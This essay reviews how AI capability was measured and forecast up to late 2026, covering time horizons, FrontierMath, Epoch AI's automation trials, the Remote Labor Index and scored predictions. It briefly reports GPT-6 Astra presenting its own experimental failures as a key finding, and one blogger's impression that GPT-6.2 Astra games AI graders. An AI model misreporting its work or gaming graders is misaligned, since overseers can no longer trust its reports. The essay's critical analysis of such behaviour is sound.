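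Each month's curve is fitted to only two rates, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. Researchers may also have delegated harder work by October. Still, the pattern would make sense if agents are quickly getting better at long tasks while a persistent share of requests fails at every length.

Naam is therefore right that an hour on METR's chart isn't an hour of an AI researcher's work, and that people who need dependable agents should expect much less than the chart suggests. His claim that real progress is much slower than the chart suggests depends on using an 80% success rate. If the gap were fixed, even a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. So it matters a great deal whether the gap is growing, and seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell.

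### A 40-hour horizon and a week-long plan

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 40 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* points out that this doesn't mean an agent can work unattended for that long. An agent might finish such a task in an afternoon, or spend days on it and fail.

A 40-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can dependably do a week's work. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a poor test of systems whose main weakness has been unreliability. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape as Claude Mythos Preview's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% becomes about eight hours at 80% and little more than one hour at 95%. The one-hour figure is especially rough, but an employer would probably want a success rate of at least 95% before leaving an agent alone with a customer's project.

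The task also differs from a multi-day plan. The engineers who wrote the payment code took about three working days, starting with 3,000 words that explained exactly what it had to do. In a company, somebody would first have to find out which rules the finance department wanted, discover that two of them conflict, and persuade someone to choose, and the plan would change each time. Getting instructions as clear as METR's might take much of the week.

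Still, a 40-hour horizon is evidence against one reason Ngo expected agents to lag, which was that they would lose track of their goal as tasks got longer. A task that takes an engineer a week involves many decisions that depend on earlier ones, and an agent that often lost track of its goal wouldn't complete half of such tasks.

Agents may already be better at this kind of work than the people METR hired, who failed most of the longest tasks. Some of those people may have given up early because they had little reason to continue. But Ngo compared AI with the best humans, and METR hasn't timed leading engineers on week-long projects of their own.

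## Exhausted benchmarks and work judged by experts

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Tests with an answer key become too easy even sooner, because somebody has to know the answers before a program can mark the test. Once a model gets nearly every question right, a better model can't score much higher, which researchers call saturation.

An author can sometimes start from an answer and write a question they couldn't have solved themselves. For example, they can easily multiply two huge prime numbers on a computer and ask a model to factor the product, which is far harder. This is little help with most research, such as finding a cure for a disease, because nobody has the answer to start from.

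Errors in the answer key lower the maximum score further. MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, was a standard measure of AI for years. Lee reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. If it was marked wrong on every faulty question, those questions account for about two-thirds of the marks it lost.

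### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, is much harder than MMLU. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the research-level problems. Each problem has a definite final answer, so a program can check a model's answer against the key.

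In July 2025, when FrontierMath's Tier 4 was new, the best model solved 6.3% of it (Wolf, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and its GPT-5.2 Pro 31%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% (Digital Applied, *FrontierMath v2*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems left in the tier.

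The later scores come from a corrected set. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Digital Applied found that scores rose for all models after the corrections, but their ranking hardly changed.

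OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring before the correction. This doesn't seem to have helped its models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 OpenAI had never seen (50%).

Rising Tier 4 scores were a useful early sign that AI would solve major open problems. When the best score was 6%, AI had not yet solved an open problem in a way that specialists widely admired. It did so in May 2026, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in the same month as the 98% score. But the score was a poor guide to how many open problems a model could solve. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the Erdős set.

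Part of the reason is that somebody had already solved every Tier 4 problem, so each one could be solved with known methods, whereas an open problem may need a method nobody has invented. Tier 4 problems also require only an answer, not a proof, so a model can get full marks on some of them by working out a few small cases and finding the pattern, without explaining why it holds.

The test also can't distinguish between the strongest systems any more. OpenAI's internal model solved problems much harder than any GPT-6 Astra is known to have solved alone, but on Tier 4 it could beat Astra by only one problem.

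### What could replace the answer key

One contributor to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* thinks this kind of test still has a future, arguing that it now takes more ingenuity to build one that models fail, but that people have managed it after earlier jumps in ability. Researchers have also turned to three kinds of evidence that don't need an answer key.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it costs | How it can mislead |
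|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on open problems | Results beyond anything people have published | Up to $300 for each attempt on the Erdős set | Successes are few and uneven, and there is no human score to compare them with |
| Real work graded by experts | Poor judgement, missed details and work that a client would reject | Computing, plus an expert's time for every result | Experts disagree, and their standards may change |
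| Records of actual use | Failures caused by vague requests, broken tools and changing goals | Little for a company that already keeps logs | People choose which tasks to delegate |

A test made of open problems has no ceiling, but a score of 3% is hard to interpret because nobody knows beforehand which problems are nearly solved and which are hopeless. If another model solved four of the 68 Erdős problems instead of two, it might be twice as good, or it might have been lucky with the extra two.

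Records of use, by contrast, provide plenty of data but no control over the tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on easy requests and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If users respond by raising the share of hard requests from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate falls from 68% to 60%, even though the agent has improved on both kinds of request.

Adoption figures are an even poorer measure of ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years of its mass-market introduction. That is strong evidence that people find AI useful, but not that it can finish any particular job without them.

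The most direct way to study judgement is to have experts grade the work, as METR did with its evaluation-design tasks. Two larger efforts have used expert grading on ordinary paid work.

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of the institute's researchers proposed testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, and retesting it as it improves. He tried this with tasks from his own job in February 2026, and the AI agents failed all of them.

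Epoch AI then built a larger version, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had a rubric for each task listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that the institute could safely hand the task over to a model.

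In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

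A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why the missing requirements matter. Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, but it allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the report could have drawn a false conclusion, and an automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed the work.

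Epoch AI ran the test again in November with six newer models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees.

Models may still have been improving, since a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% and still fail every task. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. That makes sense for an institute that wants to know what AI still can't do, but a test that drops tasks once models master them will always make AI look as if it has mastered nothing. Eleven tasks from one research institute are also too few to represent office work in general.

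### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, the freelance test on which the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, covers far more kinds of work. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them and earned over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project.

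An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide by majority vote whether it fails, meets or exceeds the standard. Scale Labs, which runs these evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

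Scores have risen since the launch, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some of this rise probably comes from better harnesses. For the three newest models, the researchers provided more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, since both had this setup. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but mainly because it costs more to run.

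The judges have to look closely, because an attractive picture can hide poor work. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block.

The researchers tried to save money by building an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. They tuned it on older models until its average matched the human verdicts, then gave it work from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, but its acceptance rates showed a sixfold improvement over the older models, while the human rates showed an improvement of two or two and a half times.

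AI judges are a cheap substitute for experts, but they tend to miss the mistakes that AI workers make. This is because judging work takes many of the same skills as doing it, such as using a 3D design program.

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the benchmark's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with them when they change their minds.

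AI's success on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased, which is a reason for caution about using time horizons to measure difficulty for AI. Models finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Whether anyone can measure the speed of progress

Scores are rising quickly on one test and slowly on another, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say how fast AI is really improving, because no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts, whereas test scores can show who is ahead but not by how much. If three pupils score 6, 4 and 3 out of 10 on a mathematics test, the first is probably the best, but nobody can conclude that the first is 50% better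 than the second, or that the gap between the first and second is twice the gap between the second and third.

Results measured in time horizons depend on whether one counts minutes or doublings, even though they seem to avoid this problem because an hour is a fixed unit.

| Improvement | Minutes added to the 50% horizon | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 36 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

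The improvement in time horizon from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is nearly 12 times as large as the one from GPT-4 to o1 when measured in minutes, but less than half as large when measured in doublings. Lewis adds that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, so measuring in minutes would make one version upgrade a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which he finds absurd. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady progress in AI would make horizons grow exponentially.

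Epoch AI's index has a different weakness. It relies on the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The index therefore treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%. That follows from the choice of curve, and Lewis notes that a nearly straight line fits the data about as well.

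Lewis also thinks that changes in the tests could have produced the acceleration that both Epoch AI and METR found in 2024. Developers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the best current models. He calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the newer models are strongest. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models finish its shortest tasks and move on to longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

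There are several replies to Lewis, some of which he discusses himself:

- Epoch AI holds that its index rises in proportion to capability, or at least to how impressive models seem, and that a bend in the trend reflects a real change. It found the same acceleration in mathematics scores and time horizons, but Lewis answers that these could share the same distortion.
- The exact curve may not matter much. Lewis accepts that the broad picture would survive a different one.
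- Money has equal units. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because people care about wages and unemployment directly. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt a product.
- Early thermometers disagreed too, and physicists eventually found a proper temperature scale. Lewis thinks this could happen for AI but expects it to be harder.

Lewis seems right that claims about the size or speed of progress need more support than a line on a chart. His argument weakens claims about who is ahead much less, because no scale is needed to establish that a client accepted a design or that a model proved a theorem nobody else had proved. Ngo made this second kind of claim, predicting only that the best humans would still be better. The date when AI first passes a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the scale's units either.

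### Reporting different kinds of work separately

AI can seem to be improving quickly or hardly at all, depending on the test. In February 2026 agents failed all of one researcher's tasks at Epoch AI, and in November no model met the institute's standard for employees. Between those dates, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 came close to 100%.

An average hides this difference. Suppose an index combines eight tests that a program can mark and two that need judgement. If scores rise by 40 points on each of the eight and by five on each of the two, the index rises by 33 points. For somebody whose work is half judgement, an average that gave the two kinds of test equal weight would rise by only 22.5. If that person's work also has to meet every requirement, AI may be unable to take over any more of it than before.

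Even tasks that programs can mark need separate scores for each subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index this way. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a software company that chose by the overall score would pick the weaker model for its work.

The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, but one would expect this pattern from a model trained heavily on work that software can score.

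A useful report on AI progress would therefore give separate results for questions with known answers, open problems, work that experts grade and physical tasks. For each, it should give the model's reliability, the cost and a comparison with human performance.

A model may not solve the same problems each time it takes a test. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of the 48 problems, but they solved eight different problems between them, so the model solved only four both times. OpenAI gave a more useful kind of figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company says the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet test correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

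The cost of a successful project should include the failed attempts. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each Remote Labor Index project. If it always spent that much, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the $580 a professional earned for an average project. The true figure is lower because most projects finished under the limit, but somebody also has to check six or seven deliveries to find one good enough. On Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, The Decoder puts Fable 5's cost at over $31 a task. It met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, so each complete success cost about $1,000.

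Settings can also distort the comparison. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. But OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting, which uses the most computing, and Astra at a lower one.

Reports most often leave out the human comparison, partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. The Remote Labor Index avoided most of this expense by using projects that professionals had already completed for paying clients. These projects provide a clear standard, but each reflects the work of one competent freelancer rather than the best humans in the field.

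## How forecasts about these tasks have fared

The table scores Ngo's claims at his deadline, the end of 2025, and again a year later. "Held" means the claim was true on that date. The second date isn't part of his forecast, so a claim that failed only in 2026 doesn't count against him.

| Ngo's claim | It holds if | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best humans lead at new theorems | Leading mathematicians settle more of the important open problems | Held: AI's best-known claims were old results or an easier version of a problem | Failed: AI had a central part in the unit-distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results |
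| The best humans lead at other scientific breakthroughs | People produce more results that others have repeated and used | Held: people still chose the questions and ran the experiments | Held: no general AI system has such a result yet |
| The best humans lead at plans lasting several days | Leading people finish such work more dependably | Held: the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects | Held for most work, unclear for well-tested software, where an engineer still had to correct the agents |
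| The best humans lead at typical manual work | Robots do worse than good workers at most ordinary jobs | Held: robots did well only at a few controlled jobs | Held: a leading robot finished 56% of simple household tasks |
| Networks have proved at least one new theorem | An AI system proves something nobody had proved | Held: Google DeepMind's systems proved a new result about Kakeya sets | Held |
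| Networks beat any human at any ten-minute office computer task | Nobody can name a task that people do better | Failed: a betting market settled against it | Probably failed: the best agents still fail some everyday tasks every time |
| Networks review papers better than most peer reviewers | They write better reviews and find more of the important errors | Unclear: bettors leaned towards yes | Unclear: AI reviewers catch small slips but judge importance poorly |

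All four claims about people held at the deadline, but someone who assumed in 2023 that nothing would change would also have got them right. The three claims about networks were harder to get right, and Ngo's one clear mistake among them was to expect too much of AI.

The verdict on theorems is the most open to dispute, and it covers only conjectures people had already stated. Ngo listed theorems as one kind of scientific breakthrough, but by December 2026 theorems and other breakthroughs needed separate verdicts.

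### Markets that turned on a word

Several of Ngo's claims had markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price is a rough probability. In the market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, the creator invited people to suggest tasks that AI couldn't do, judged the suggestions personally and settled the market as "no" in January 2026.

The claim was about any such task, so a single good counterexample was enough to refute it. One trader pointed this out while betting against it. The claim would have failed even if a model did 99% of office tasks better than people. METR had found in 2024 that the best models completed about half of a set of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes, but that was an average, and the market's outcome depended on the worst case.

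The wording caused more trouble in Manifold's *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem*, which stood at 38% in April 2025. Traders asked whether AlphaFold or a faster sorting method that a neural network found in 2023 would count. One thought a neural network must already have produced a new theorem. Another regretted betting 1,000 in play money on "no" after noticing that the market accepted either a theorem or a breakthrough, whereas Ngo had treated theorems as a type of breakthrough. So the 38% reflected doubts about how the creator would rule as well as about AI.

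Manifold's market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* stood at 73% in August 2025. Its creator sensibly planned to settle it by asking Ngo two separate questions in January 2026: whether people prefer the AI's reviews when they don't know who wrote them, and whether the AI is better at finding important errors. Both questions compared the AI with the median reviewer at a recent machine-learning conference. If Ngo's answers differed, the market would settle at 50%. An AI system could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because it can write a polished review without noticing that the paper is wrong.

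### Bets on mathematics

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, each estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* lists Christiano's estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky wanted to ignore a further rule, that developers must publish the system beforehand, because it could exclude a capable system for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

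AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though none solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several got full marks a year later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had both thought gold by 2025 unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally on this question should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest shift.

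In June 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) shows a final forecast of 0.1% from 87 forecasters, and AI did not solve one by then. The blogger jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast that one family of OpenAI models had a 60% chance of solving one in 2025. Those models did not, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only about eight months after his deadline.

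OpenAI's own forecast was too cautious. In 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Although it had better information about its models than almost anyone, its forecast was off by more than a year on the problem it later worked on.

Two people made a $1,000 bet on whether AI would produce any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge. In May 2026 Litt called AI's unit-distance result exciting in itself, so the bet looks decided more than four years early. A harder bet, which Tamay Besiroglu made with Litt in 2025, is still open. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, for at most $100,000 of computing each.

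### What AI researchers expected

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about many milestones. The researchers' combined answers put the chance at 50% or more that by 2028 AI would, on its own, build a payment-processing website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model. Both are software tasks with easily tested results, and agents had moved well past that level by late 2026.

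The surveys also include a question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast puts the chance of this at 50%.

| Survey | Every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait shrank from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the last, eight years later. If the expected date hadn't moved, the wait would have shrunk only to 37 years.

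AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026, when they were already more than 18 months old. Comparing them with the 2023 answers shows how opinion changed over about 14 months, well before AI's main successes in mathematics. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey sampled from.

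When the question in the same survey was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, or 56 years later. This difference in wording moved the date about three times as much as eight years of AI progress did. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers.

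### Forecasts that were too fast

Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata scored overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Another forecaster expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best score was 37.2%. As jessicata notes, people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions, so the collection isn't a fair sample of opinion.

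Forecasts about self-driving cars can be checked over a longer period. Rodney Brooks has kept a list of the dates that companies and executives gave for them. Brooks (2023) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that none of these predictions had come true by then, even late. A year later he reported that Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had taken all 950 of its cars off American roads. He added that Cruise had made the cars sound fully self-driving, although staff were ready to steer them remotely through difficult situations.

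### Why the errors ran in both directions

Forecasters misjudged both mathematics and cars because they tended to rank tasks by how hard people find them. Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, whereas hardly anyone can do useful work on the Navier–Stokes equations, so self-driving cars seemed likely to come first. Feedback is a better guide to where AI improves fastest. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed the year's evidence in July 2026, reports that METR and many others have found it to be perhaps the best single predictor (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

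Forecasters also treated the first success and dependable performance as one event, but the two can be years apart even when progress is very fast. A system that succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts has odds of 1 to 99. Succeeding 99 times in 100 means odds of 99 to 1, which are 9,801 times higher, or a little over 13 doublings. If the odds double whenever METR's time horizon does, about every 3.6 months, the change takes about four years.

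A theorem only has to be proved once, while a taxi company needs a self-driving system that succeeds much more than 99% of the time. If AI systems for both tasks reached a 1% success rate on the same day and a forecaster gave a single date for solving both, that date would be too late for the theorem and too early for the taxi.

Some forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to rise from 72% at the start of 2025 to about 90% by the end of the year. It ended near 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model at some point. That combined total is close to the forecast, but no single model reached it in one run.

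Vague wording made these mistakes harder to see. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had passed eight hours by then at 50% success but not at 80%, so whether he was right depends on the success rate required. Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months was also ambiguous. After jessicata scored it as false, readers argued about whether he meant lines of code or useful work, and whether he meant Anthropic or the whole world.

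The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, was more careful when it predicted that an AI agent would make a discovery from start to finish. Its test requires the agent to choose a worthwhile hypothesis, decide what evidence matters, run or direct the experiment, cope with a negative result and produce something that other scientists take seriously. AlphaEvolve's matrix method does not meet this test because people chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and decided that the answer mattered.

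Ngo avoided one of these mistakes. He made separate predictions about AI proving its first new theorem and AI surpassing the best mathematicians, and he wrote that people would stay ahead at pursuing plans "robustly". His forecast was weaker in grouping theorems with other breakthroughs, because that grouping was based on what humans find difficult.

### What forecasters expected by late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In spring 2026 it asked when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions)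 and 2037 for the public.

These dates already look late. The experts also expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of about 3.1 hours for Mythos in May, before the survey closed. A rough calculation from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour figure suggests that its 80% horizon is near eight hours. If so, the experts' 2030 milestone was reached about four years early. The panel had made a similar mistake before. Its median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that this forecast substantially underestimated progress.

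AI forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario gave a rough median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. By late 2025, the project's newer model gave May 2031 for automated coding and March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher, using the median assumptions of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters. But the project's November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would probably require something close to a superhuman researcher.

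*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is slightly more cautious. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. Such extrapolations are based mostly on tasks that a program can score.

In July 2026, by contrast, Metaculus forecasters expected what the site calls "weakly general AI" to arrive later than they had predicted in 2025. To count, a single system must pass a fixed list of tests that includes holding a convincing conversation and playing an old video game. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests.

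Some people still expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for this view in jessicata's collection, on the grounds that organisations change slowly and an AI system can't learn dangerous work by making mistakes at it. This forecast is mainly about use, so it is hardly affected by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could be checked without reorganising a hospital or risking an accident.

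Their argument is much stronger for robots and laboratory science, where the cars are a fair precedent. Gary Marcus made a shorter-term version of it in 2025, predicting that home robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". He was mostly right. Humanoids are on sale, but they still rely on remote human help.
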